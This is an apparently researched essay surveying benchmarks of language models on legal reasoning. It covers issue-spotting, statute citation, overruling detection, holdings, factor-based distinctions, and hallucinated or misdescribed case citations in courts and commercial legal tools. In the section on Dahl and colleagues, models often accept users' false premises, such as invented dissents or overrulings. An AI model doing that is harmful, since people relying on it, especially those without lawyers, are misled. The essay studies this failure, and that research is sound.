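Open-ended tests are closer to the work lawyers do. In the spring of 2024, Peoples (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analysis*, gave five AI systems seven exercises from a textbook for first-year law students. He asked for answers in IRAC form and gave up to two points per exercise for each step, so the maximum for a step was 14. The systems scored between 11.2 and 13.3 on identifying the issue and between 7.9 and 12.6 on applying the rule. Partial credit was worth 1.3 points, so a system that only partly applied the rule in every exercise would have scored 9.1. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 12.6, and the other four scored about 9.1 or less.

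One exercise concerns a man who wants to keep his dog in a homeless shelter. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a service animal must be individually trained, and the facts mention no training. GPT-3.5, Gemini and the legal research product Lexis+ AI all addressed the right broad issue, whether the dog was a service animal, but none recognized that the missing training settles it. Lexis+ AI quoted the definition, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini reasoned that the dog might qualify because it could knock pills out of its owner's hand.

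This is a small study with one grader, and Peoples does not claim that its results are statistically significant. His exercises also supply the relevant rules or cases, which strongly hint at the issue.

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives models fewer hints. It has 850 questions on Chinese law, drawn from real cases and consultations. In 60 of them, a member of the public asks for advice but leaves out facts that would decide the matter, and the model earns points by asking about those facts. The person may also name the wrong issue. For example, someone who lost money in an illegal fundraising scheme may complain of fraud, which is a different crime in China.

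GPT-5.2 did best on these consultations with 79.6%, compared with 47.9% for GPT-4o. It scored lower on analysing cases (66.4%) and drafting documents (68.6%). The consultations are few, but as in Peoples's results, the better models found issues more reliably than they applied the law to them.

Models missed issues in a different way on the drafting questions. Some of these questions requested a claim that the client wanted to file in the wrong court or had no right to bring. The models were not asked whether the claim should be drafted, so they had to notice the problem themselves. DeepSeek and Kimi models in particular often drafted the claim as instructed without mentioning it.

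### Chinese benchmarks and a system based on codes

LexEval, a Chinese benchmark of about 14,000 questions, sorts its tasks by mental ability instead of by IRAC step. Hu and colleagues describe its six levels as memorization, understanding, logical inference, discrimination, generation and ethics. Memorization is close to LegalBench's rule-recall, and understanding is close to interpretation. Logical inference covers both application and conclusion, while issue-spotting has no level of its own. Discrimination means judging whether legal information is relevant to a situation. LegalBench mostly doesn't test this because it gives the model the rule. Generation means drafting legal documents and arguments, which LegalBench hardly tests.

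Chinese courts work mainly from codes and other statutes, so in the rule step a lawyer has to find the right article in its current version and show that the facts fall under it, rather than construct a holding from earlier judgments. Shi and colleagues therefore grade case analysis on the statutes, the facts, the reasoning that connects them and the conclusion.

The models scored lowest on citing statutes. GPT-5.2 earned 88.3% of the points for facts, 69.9% for conclusions and 60.4% for reasoning, but only 48.6% for statutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest statute score, at 53.6%. Several models cited articles that had been repealed or replaced, and some cited the correct article but described its content incorrectly. Citing a repealed article is similar to relying on an overruled case in a system based on precedent.

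In one example, a couple divorced on paper, kept living together and then disputed who owned lottery winnings. A model correctly concluded that each owned half. Its answer scored 76.5 out of 80 from a grader without a rubric, but 49 with the rubric. The rubric score included full marks for the conclusion but 5 out of 20 for the statutes, because the answer cited the article that presumes joint ownership and left out the one on dividing joint property. The answer also treated a disputed receipt as a question of fraud and did not consider whether one of the couple had signed it under a serious misunderstanding.

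A legal code makes part of the grading easier, because graders can check whether an answer cites the relevant article. They still need judgment to decide whether a misunderstanding was serious enough.

No model did well overall. GPT-5.2 came first with 69.7% and GPT-5 second with 67.8%, though this order is uncertain because GPT-5.2's reported drafting average is higher than both scores used to calculate it. A Gemini model graded the answers, and its scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 with those of human experts, depending on the type of question.

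### Whether the parts add up to the whole

The case for a benchmark like LegalBench is that a model that is good at each step of legal analysis should be good at the whole. *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023) objects that Guha and colleagues never had a model work through all four IRAC steps on a single case, which they agree is a limitation. A student who misses an issue in an exam will also leave out the rule and application that go with it, but in LegalBench, failing an issue-spotting question doesn't affect the model's later tasks.

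The inputs are also short, far shorter than a real case file. When the project began, most models could process only a few pages at a time. In the 2023 results, all three commercial models averaged at least 88% when classifying single contract clauses. On company disclosures of one or two pages, they averaged about 75%. GPT-4 scored 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about excerpts from merger agreements. Length explains only part of the drop in scores, since questions with more options are also harder.

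Tasks that supply the rule also don't test whether a model can find it. In one of the exercises that Peoples used, a lawyer has to oppose a last-minute request for a jury trial in Indiana. The exercise doesn't mention the court rule that a party who fails to ask in time gives up the right to a jury. Lexis+ AI and Gemini found this rule. Claude, which had the highest total score in the study, missed it, and so did GPT-3.5 and Copilot. All five still reached the right conclusion, so a test of the conclusion alone would have shown no difference between them. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, the systems did progressively worse on the two harder statutory exercises.

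More direct evidence comes from a scoring rule that Shi and colleagues used for some questions, which gave credit for reasoning only if the answer addressed the intermediate questions in the correct logical order. Under this rule, the top models' reasoning scores fell by more than six points.

Models that score similarly on separate tasks can also score very differently on legal reasoning as a whole. GPT-5.2 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.8% and 80.1% on LegalBench, but 69.7% and 35.8% on PLawBench. Some of the PLawBench gap may come from differences in their knowledge of Chinese law.

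The same pattern appears in American law. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a model is given tools for searching case law and the web and must write a full answer to a lawyer's research question. Practising lawyers listed what each answer must contain, a little over nine items on average, and an answer passes only if it contains all of them. On 5 November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8% of the questions.

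The model could still be good at the individual steps despite that figure. If it met each requirement 94% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass a question with an average number of requirements only about 56% of the time. Strict scoring can therefore explain why the scores are so much lower than on LegalBench, but not why the models rank differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is fifth on LegalBench with 87.4% but passed 20.7% of the research questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 is 53rd with 83.6% but passed 43.8%. The two tests partly agree, since the top three models on LegalBench all passed about half of the research questions or more. Some of the difference in ranking probably comes from skill at searching rather than at law.

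The models had the most difficulty reconciling sources, for example when courts disagree or two bodies of law overlap. The average pass rate was 20.7% on these questions and 28.4% overall, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. By area of law, the average was lowest in family law, at 15.9%. This may be partly because family courts often decide by broad standards such as the best interests of the child, but there were only 22 family law questions, and the law also varies from state to state. LegalBench has little resembling either kind of question, because its tasks supply one rule at a time and leave out cases on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

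## Tests of reading and distinguishing precedents

LegalBench mostly leaves out the cases that a rule comes from. In other tests, the model receives court decisions, or a coded summary of them, and must determine whether a case is still good law, what the court decided, or how the case differs from a new dispute.

### Whether a case is still good law

The simplest version is the Overruling task, in which a model must decide whether a sentence from a judgment overrules an earlier case. Casetext, a legal research company, supplied the sentences, which lawyers had labelled. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) considered this task easier than their others because overruling sentences contain typical key words that even simple programs detect. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), later models trained on 2,000 of these sentences did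 very well on 400 others.

In practice, a lawyer first has to find the sentence that overrules a precedent. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) therefore tested five models on whole opinions. It used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from a Congressional Research Service reference work. In each pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models were given the later decision, including any dissents, with a median length of 17,607 words.

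The researchers set three tasks for each pair. In the first, the model had to name the overruled case, or all of them if there were several. In the second, it had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one. In the third, it had to answer the reverse question, whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
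|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |

Some wrong answers were incomplete. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court overruled two decisions, but a model named only one of them. Other wrong answers gave a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. When asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925.

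Flash-Lite and Qwen3 named the right cases less than 3% of the time. These scores are oddly low, since the opinion states the overruling outright and the same version of Qwen3 came first on a much harder task about distinguishing precedents. A technical fault may have contributed.

GPT-5 did much worse on older cases. It named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of the 154 decisions since 1954, but only 54% of the 65 from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of the 17 before that. The drop is too large to be explained by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 75% to 72% and then 65%, and the last figure is based on just 17 decisions, so it may not do worse on older cases.

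Zhang, Savelka and Ashley attribute the drop to archaic language and citation styles. Recall from training data could also explain it. Lawyers and journalists have written a lot about recent overrulings, so a model may know that *Payne* overruled two cases without finding this in the opinion. The researchers don't report testing the models without the opinions, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

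### Two tasks with a fixed answer

All five models did better at rejecting the reversed claim than at confirming the real one. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley take this as evidence of "shallow logical heuristics rather than deep legal comprehension". They are right that a model can reject the reversed claim just by comparing the years, but the study's design does not show why the models failed to confirm real overrulings.

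The correct answer is always "true" in the second task and always "false" in the third. A model that tends to answer "false" will therefore lose points on the second task and gain them on the third, however well it understands the opinions. GPT-5's errors are consistent with that tendency, since it answered "false" to 55 of the 236 real overrulings and "unknown" to only three.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors don't fit that explanation. It answered "unknown" to 131 real overrulings and "false" to only five. A general tendency to answer "unknown" would also have lowered its score on the reversed claims, since that answer counts as wrong in both tasks, but the model got all of the reversed claims right.

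Gemini also seems to have had the information it needed. It correctly named the overruled case for 173 pairs when asked an open question, but confirmed the overruling for only 100 when asked directly. It therefore failed to confirm the overruling in at least 73 pairs where it could name the overruled case. The researchers call "unknown" a desirable answer when a model cannot work out the relationship, but Gemini could identify the relationship in these pairs.

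A better test would include later decisions that follow or distinguish the earlier case without overruling it. The dataset has none, so a program that answered "true" whenever the first case named was the later one would score 100% on both tasks without using the text of the opinions.

### Treatment short of overruling

A precedent can lose force without being overruled, as *Ritter* did in Michigan. Commercial services called citators employ editors who label how each later case treated an earlier one. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on this task, using 239 real citations. The answer key comes from Paul Hellyer's earlier study of citators' mistakes, and it leaves out the citations he considered open to reasonable disagreement.

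Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels, at 79.1%. Answering "limited or distinguished" every time would have scored 65.3%, or 33 fewer correct citations, because that label was acceptable for 156 of the 239 citations. Gemini also missed 9 of the 30 citations in which the later court overruled or otherwise invalidated the precedent, or recognized that another court had, and these are the most serious errors for a lawyer. With the full set of finer labels, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 67.7%.

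Some of the errors are debatable. One court wrote that the rule in *In re Matthews* had led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model labelled this as criticism, while the answer key labelled it "not followed", and both labels are accurate.

The model's error on *Kail v. Heckler* was clearer. The later court corrected a party who had read *Kail* too broadly, and the model treated this as narrowing *Kail* itself. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a similar error. Several models rejected valid citations because the cited case appeared in a passage that distinguished or criticized a different case. The researchers had at most 27 valid citations of each kind.

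Demir and Canbaz are inconsistent about how much text the models received in their test. They write in one place that the models got only the paragraphs discussing the precedent and in another that they got the full opinion. With the full opinion, the models would also have had to find those paragraphs.

### What a case stands for

To use a case that is still good law, a reader must know what it decided. American courts often cite a case and add its holding in brackets, for example "(holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store)". Zheng and colleagues built a second test, CaseHOLD, from such citations. The model gets a passage from a judgment with the holding removed and must choose the correct holding from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

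*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models available in October 2026 on the 5,314 test questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.2% right, GPT-6 Luna 77.6% and Claude Haiku 5.5 75.2%, compared with 67.4% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would get 20%. The newer models are mostly cheap and were run on their lowest reasoning settings, so the companies' best models would probably score higher.

All the passages come from public judgments, so there is a serious concern that the models answer from memory. When Demir showed the models only the citation, the strongest still chose the right holding about three times in four. But when he kept the passage and hid the case names and citations, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. So the models can recall many of the cases but usually don't need to. He could not rule out that the passages themselves were in the training data.

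Demir also tested what happens when the right holding is missing. He replaced it with a similar holding from another case in 1,670 questions. He also gave every question a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a holding in 37.8% of the questions where none was right. GPT-6 Luna did so in 67.1%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1% and GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%.

This makes the 88.2% less impressive. In the original test, a model can succeed by picking which of five holdings fits the passage best. A lawyer checking a citation needs to know whether the case supports the point at all, and the best of five options may not. A judge may object to a real case cited for something it did not decide as much as to an invented one.

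A more cautious model can reject more correct answers. Demir also tested Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. When a question had no correct holding among its options, Jev chose a wrong one only 30.1% of the time. But when the correct holding was there, Jev rejected it 26.2% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the six text-generating models.

Combining two models helped somewhat. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another probability-based model agreed, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of all answers to 9.4%. But 12.7% of questions, up from 3.0%, then needed a person's attention even though the right holding was among the options.

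CaseHOLD also doesn't test the hard task of deciding how broadly to state a precedent's holding, because the citing court has already done that. In the case of the snail in the ginger beer, the model would only have to pick the court's statement of the holding over four holdings from other cases.

### Comparing cases by their factors

A lawyer arguing that a precedent should or should not govern a new case has to compare the facts of the two. Researchers in AI and law built programs to do this long before language models. Kevin Ashley's HYPO compared trade secret disputes along dimensions that favoured one side or the other, and Vincent Aleven's CATO turned these into a list of 26 factors.

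A factor is a typical pattern of facts that gives a reason to decide for one party. In a trade secret case, where the plaintiff claims that the defendant wrongfully took or used confidential business information, one factor favoring the plaintiff is that he took security measures. A factor favoring the defendant is that the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum. Bench-Capon (2021) explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* how CATO uses factors to build an argument in three steps. One side cites the favorable precedent that shares the most factors with the new case. The other side distinguishes that precedent or cites a counterexample. The first side then tries to downplay the difference or distinguishes the counterexample.

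Whether a difference matters depends on what it helps to prove, so CATO puts its 26 factors at the bottom of a hierarchy. Above them are broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. At the top are the legal issues, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship.

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and colleagues turned this scheme into a test for language models. They write the current case's factors as F₁, the precedent's factors as F₂, the precedent's winner as o₂, and the side that a factor f favours as s(f). Then f is a distinction if either

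- f ∈ F₂, f ∉ F₁ and s(f) = o₂, or
- f ∈ F₁, f ∉ F₂ and s(f) ≠ o₂.

In other words, the side that won the precedent has lost an advantage, or the side that lost it has gained one.

A distinction between two cases is significant if a lawyer can emphasize it and her opponent cannot downplay it. The lawyer can emphasize it if it supports at least one concern or issue that nothing in the other case supports for the same side. Her opponent can downplay it if it supports at least one concern or issue that something different in the other case supports for that side.

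Links in the hierarchy are strong or weak, and a factor's path to a concern is weak if any link on it is weak. Support through a weak path doesn't count if the other side has a factor in the same case with a strong path to the same concern.

### A significant distinction, step by step

In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, Company A sues a former employee for taking its trade secrets. The employee knew the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. The employee's lawyer cites a precedent in which Company B sued a former employee and lost because it had no security measures.

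Security measures were missing in both cases, so that factor is not a distinction. The waiver is present only in the current case, but it favours the employee, whose side won the precedent. It strengthens his case, so Company A cannot use it to distinguish the precedent. The employee's knowledge is also present only in the current case, but it favours the company, whose side lost the precedent. It meets the second condition and is the only distinction.

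The employee's knowledge supports the concern that he had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports the issue of a confidential relationship. Company B had nothing to support either, so Company A's lawyer can emphasize the difference and the employee's lawyer can't downplay it, which makes the distinction significant.

The result would change if Company B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Company B would then have lost despite also having evidence of a confidential relationship. The employee's lawyer could answer that his client's knowledge adds nothing beyond what the earlier court had already found insufficient.

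### Why the scores fall

Zhang and colleagues tested models on three tasks, each with 253 invented pairs of cases and four factors in each case. The first task was to list the distinctions between the cases, the second was to judge a single distinction, and the third was to find every significant distinction in a pair. Five reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, and one model without such steps all scored 100% on the first task. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical score for the third task. It assumes that a model has to judge four distinctions, as in one pair the researchers discuss in detail, and makes independent errors at the rate in the first column.

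| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones | Expected with four judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 78.7% | 34.0% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% | 18% |

The researchers describe the fall as a collapse, but part of it comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. For Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the accumulation of small chances of error explains most of the fall, but it does not explain the results of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On that basis, GPT-5 should have scored about 61% even with six distinctions to judge. These two models apparently judge a distinction much less reliably when they also have to keep track of several others.

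In one example, gpt-oss-120b missed a single path in the hierarchy, and its whole answer scored zero. The plaintiff in the current case could point to identical products, which help to show that the defendant used improper means. The precedent did not have that factor, so the model called the distinction significant. It missed that the plaintiff in the precedent could point to invasive techniques, which also support a finding of improper means and so allow the defendant to downplay the difference.

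Models often generated longer reasoning for answers they got wrong, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. The researchers call this pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Difficult questions would also produce the pattern, since they take more reasoning and lead to more mistakes. The results don't show that reasoning makes models less accurate. Without reasoning, Qwen3 scored 30.0% on judging one distinction and zero on finding them all.

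That 30.0% is hard to interpret because the paper gives two versions of the task. In the text, the model must give two yes-or-no answers and get both right, so guessing would score about 25%. In the printed prompt, the model gives only one yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

### From a story to a list of factors

The invented cases consist only of factor codes. This makes the answer key exact, but it means someone has already done much of the work of applying the law, which is deciding which factors fit the facts. Suppose a company keeps its recipe in a locked drawer and lets every employee use the key. Bench-Capon notes that a company's precautions may be too weak to count as a factor in its favour but still rule out the opposite factor, no security measures. The test never requires a decision about whether the locked drawer was enough, which is similar to deciding how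 long a shop may leave oil on the floor.

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for factors in ordinary text. They used models to write and label about 7,000 short passages, each containing a known factor. They then recorded the numbers that three small open models compute internally while processing each passage. A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell almost perfectly whether any of the 26 factors was present.

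But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did almost as well, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal idea separately from its usual wording. A lawyer most needs to separate the two when a witness describes familiar conduct in unfamiliar words. Doing so also matters when factors have similar wording, such as whether someone could have reverse-engineered a product and whether the defendant actually did.

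### Being bound

A significant distinction gives a lawyer a good argument, but the court may still reject it. Formal models of precedent based on CATO's factors try to define what a precedent binds a court to, and therefore when the court is free to reject a distinction.

As Bench-Capon explains, these models treat a decision as a record of which side's reasons were stronger. If a plaintiff with factors P beat a defendant with factors D, then P outweighs D. A later court is bound if deciding the other way would contradict that record. Suppose a new plaintiff has at least the factors in P, and the new defendant has none outside D. A decision for the defendant would imply that D outweighs P, so the court must decide for the plaintiff. If the plaintiff lacks a factor in P, or the defendant has one outside D, a decision for the defendant would not contradict the record, so the court may decide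 either way.

On this account, the precedent about Company B does not bind the court in Company A's case. Company B had no factors in its favour, so its defeat shows only that missing security measures are enough for a company to lose when no factors favour it. The employee's knowledge allows the court to decide for Company A. The court could still decide for the employee, and the waiver gives it another reason to do so.

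How far a precedent binds also depends on which factors in the winner's favor the later court counts. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court considered whether the recipe for the drink Lynchburg Lemonade could be a trade secret. The plaintiff had taken security measures and was the only one making the drink, but others could easily have copied it. The court held that ease of copying did not by itself rule out a trade secret.

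Bench-Capon reads *Mason* as showing that security measures alone outweigh ease of copying, because the passage on copying that he quotes does not mention uniqueness. On this reading, *Mason* binds courts in more cases than it would if all of the plaintiff's factors counted, since a later court could then distinguish it whenever the product was not unique.

In these tests, a model only describes a precedent, by finding out whether it is still good law or arguing about its relevance. The model never has to decide a case in which the precedent favours one party and sympathy favours the other, so the tests don't show whether it would treat the precedent as binding and reach the required result even when another seems fairer. A model could answer every question correctly and still decide for the sympathetic party, which is why researchers have also given models the case files from experiments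 on judges.

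## Invented and misdescribed precedents in actual use

Researchers testing whether a model can recognize an overruling usually give it the opinion. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting cases gives it only a question, so the model has to supply the precedents itself, from memory or by searching.

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to try to save a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. They cited at least six cases that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

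### What models remembered

Dahl and colleagues measured how often GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 get real cases wrong without a search tool. All four models are now several generations old. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and wrote 14 questions, ranging from whether a case exists to what it held. The table shows how often GPT-4, the best of the four overall, answered six of the questions incorrectly.

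| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did it affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Name a case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What did it hold? (contradictory answers) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The low error rates at the top of the table don't show much knowledge. Every case was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would make no errors on the existence question, and the models tended to say yes. The citation in the prompt also identifies Supreme Court cases, because only that court's decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. On whether a court affirmed or reversed, guessing would be wrong half the time, and GPT-4 did little better.

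Dahl and colleagues checked the answers to nine of the questions, including the first five in the table, against existing databases. They had no answer key for the five most open questions, such as what a case held. They asked each of these twice, at a temperature that lets the answer vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. For this part, they used only 100 cases from each level of court.

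Two contradictory accounts of a holding cannot both be right, but a model can repeat the same mistake without contradicting itself, so Dahl and colleagues treat the contradiction rate as a minimum for the error rate. Strictly, it is a minimum for the share of cases in which at least one of the two answers was wrong. If one answer in every contradictory pair was right, the share of GPT-4's answers about Supreme Court holdings that were wrong could be as low as 30%, which is still high.

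Average error rates over the nine questions with an answer key ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These averages depend on the mix of questions and on how readily a model declines to answer, because a refusal doesn't count as an error. GPT-4's error rate was 0.1% when it was asked directly for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, but 64% when the prompt included three worked examples. It probably declined to answer most of the direct requests, although Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as generally rare.

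The models made fewer errors about famous cases. For Supreme Court decisions, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence and were most common for the oldest and newest decisions. Most people's disputes depend on less prominent cases, often from lower courts.

The models also tended to accept a user's mistaken assumptions. When Dahl and colleagues asked about a judge's dissent in cases where that judge had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. When they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but often because it answered that the real case or judge did not exist. People without a lawyer are more likely to ask questions like these and to miss errors in the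 answers.

### Tools that search before they answer

Legal research companies sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

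In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on three products. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

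Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An accurate answer says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. "No" is false. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* is true but misgrounded, because *Miranda* is a real case that does not support the claim. They count both false and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. "Yes" without a citation is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer.

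| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it seldom gave a complete answer. It hallucinated in about 46% of its complete answers, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

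Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a California precedent on car searches as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. The same tool also stated that a court had recognized players' property rights in a video game, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. A lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for its name, but she has to read the opinion to catch errors like these.

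Better search would not have prevented all of the hallucinations. The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could often infer why an answer was wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had retrieved the right documents.

The tools did better with false premises than Dahl and colleagues' results suggest. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and the version of GPT-4 in this study often corrected the user. Part of the improvement may come from the grading, which on these questions also credited refusals that mentioned finding no relevant source.

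Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not claim that their rates apply to everything lawyers ask. The rates also describe products from the spring of 2024, so they are too old to show how often current tools fail. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the rate for tools of this kind.

### How the companies replied

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and allowed it only after they published results for the other two products. The company then responded to the 33% figure by citing an internal error rate of 10%, according to Guha, Zhang and colleagues in *There is no free benchmark* (2026). The gap may come from easier questions or a narrower definition of error, but outsiders cannot tell which because the company did not explain how it built its test.

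LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the study and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company is promising that each link leads to a real document, but not that the document supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep such a promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

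### A newer comparison without the market leaders

The most recent comparable test of products sold to lawyers appears to be Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source.

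The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools had a larger advantage in citing relevant and valid sources, averaging six points more than ChatGPT. On the overall score, which also covers presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers may have lost points because their short answers sometimes left out parts of the model answer. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

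Graders gave partial credit and took off points for omissions, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. The score therefore cannot show whether tools have improved since 2024. Vals AI's later Legal Research Bench can't show this either, because it tests models rather than finished products.

The choice of products is a bigger problem. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. At least one major company took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

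### Counting cases in court

Charlotin's database is the main record of what happens when these errors reach a court. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Most of the decisions involve invented citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed cases.

The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 1,455 by 17 May 2026. In July, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho put the number at over 1,700 in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026). Vaquill AI reports that the database had 2,184 cases on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second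 half of 2025 and about five a day from then until October 2026, with no sign that the rate rose further after May.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If there were 100,000, the 2,184 with hallucinated material would be about 2% of them, and if there were ten million, about 0.02%.

The count of 2,184 is also incomplete. It leaves out inventions that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody noticed. Misdescriptions of real cases are probably underrepresented because they are harder to spot. Each entry reflects a person's failure to check as well as a model's mistake, so the count could rise even as models improve if more people use them or trust them more.

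Better detection could also raise the count. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth, because people would then have found more cases from 2023 and 2024 as well. That argument is weak, because opposing lawyers and judges check current filings and have little reason to recheck closed cases.

### Why so little is known

Guha, who also led LegalBench, wrote *There is no free benchmark* with Ho, Julian Nyarko, Christopher Manning and others. They argue that the lack of public information results from the incentives of everyone who could provide it. Testing legal AI is expensive because experts have to grade long answers by hand, and the correct answer to a question about eviction, for example, can vary by county and from year to year.

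The companies that make the tools have the money and skill to test them, but they have reason to choose flattering tests because they also want to sell the tools. Paxton AI advertised over 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha and colleagues point out that this benchmark tested the ability to spot explicit overrulings, which even simple programs do almost perfectly. Even an honest company may not know what a realistic test would look like, because confidentiality can prevent it from seeing how clients use its product.

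Law firms know how they use the tools, but a firm that finds out which one works best has an advantage over its competitors and little reason to publish. University researchers are more independent, but they often lack funding and access to the products and to confidential client material. They get little credit for repeating an old test on new products, and journals usually require them to release their questions, which can then end up in training data. Public bodies have a duty to serve everyone but often lack technical staff.

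This analysis of incentives doesn't measure how strong each one is, but what happened with the Vals AI study fits it well. Companies had agreed to have their research tools tested in an earlier, broader study, but chose not to take part once legal research became a separate study.

Guha and colleagues propose different approaches for different budgets. With a large budget, a public body could test competing products, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for facial recognition. This would stop companies from choosing their own tests, but legal questions would need updating much more often than photographs of faces. With a smaller budget, an industry consortium could share the cost, though its largest members would probably steer it towards the work they do.

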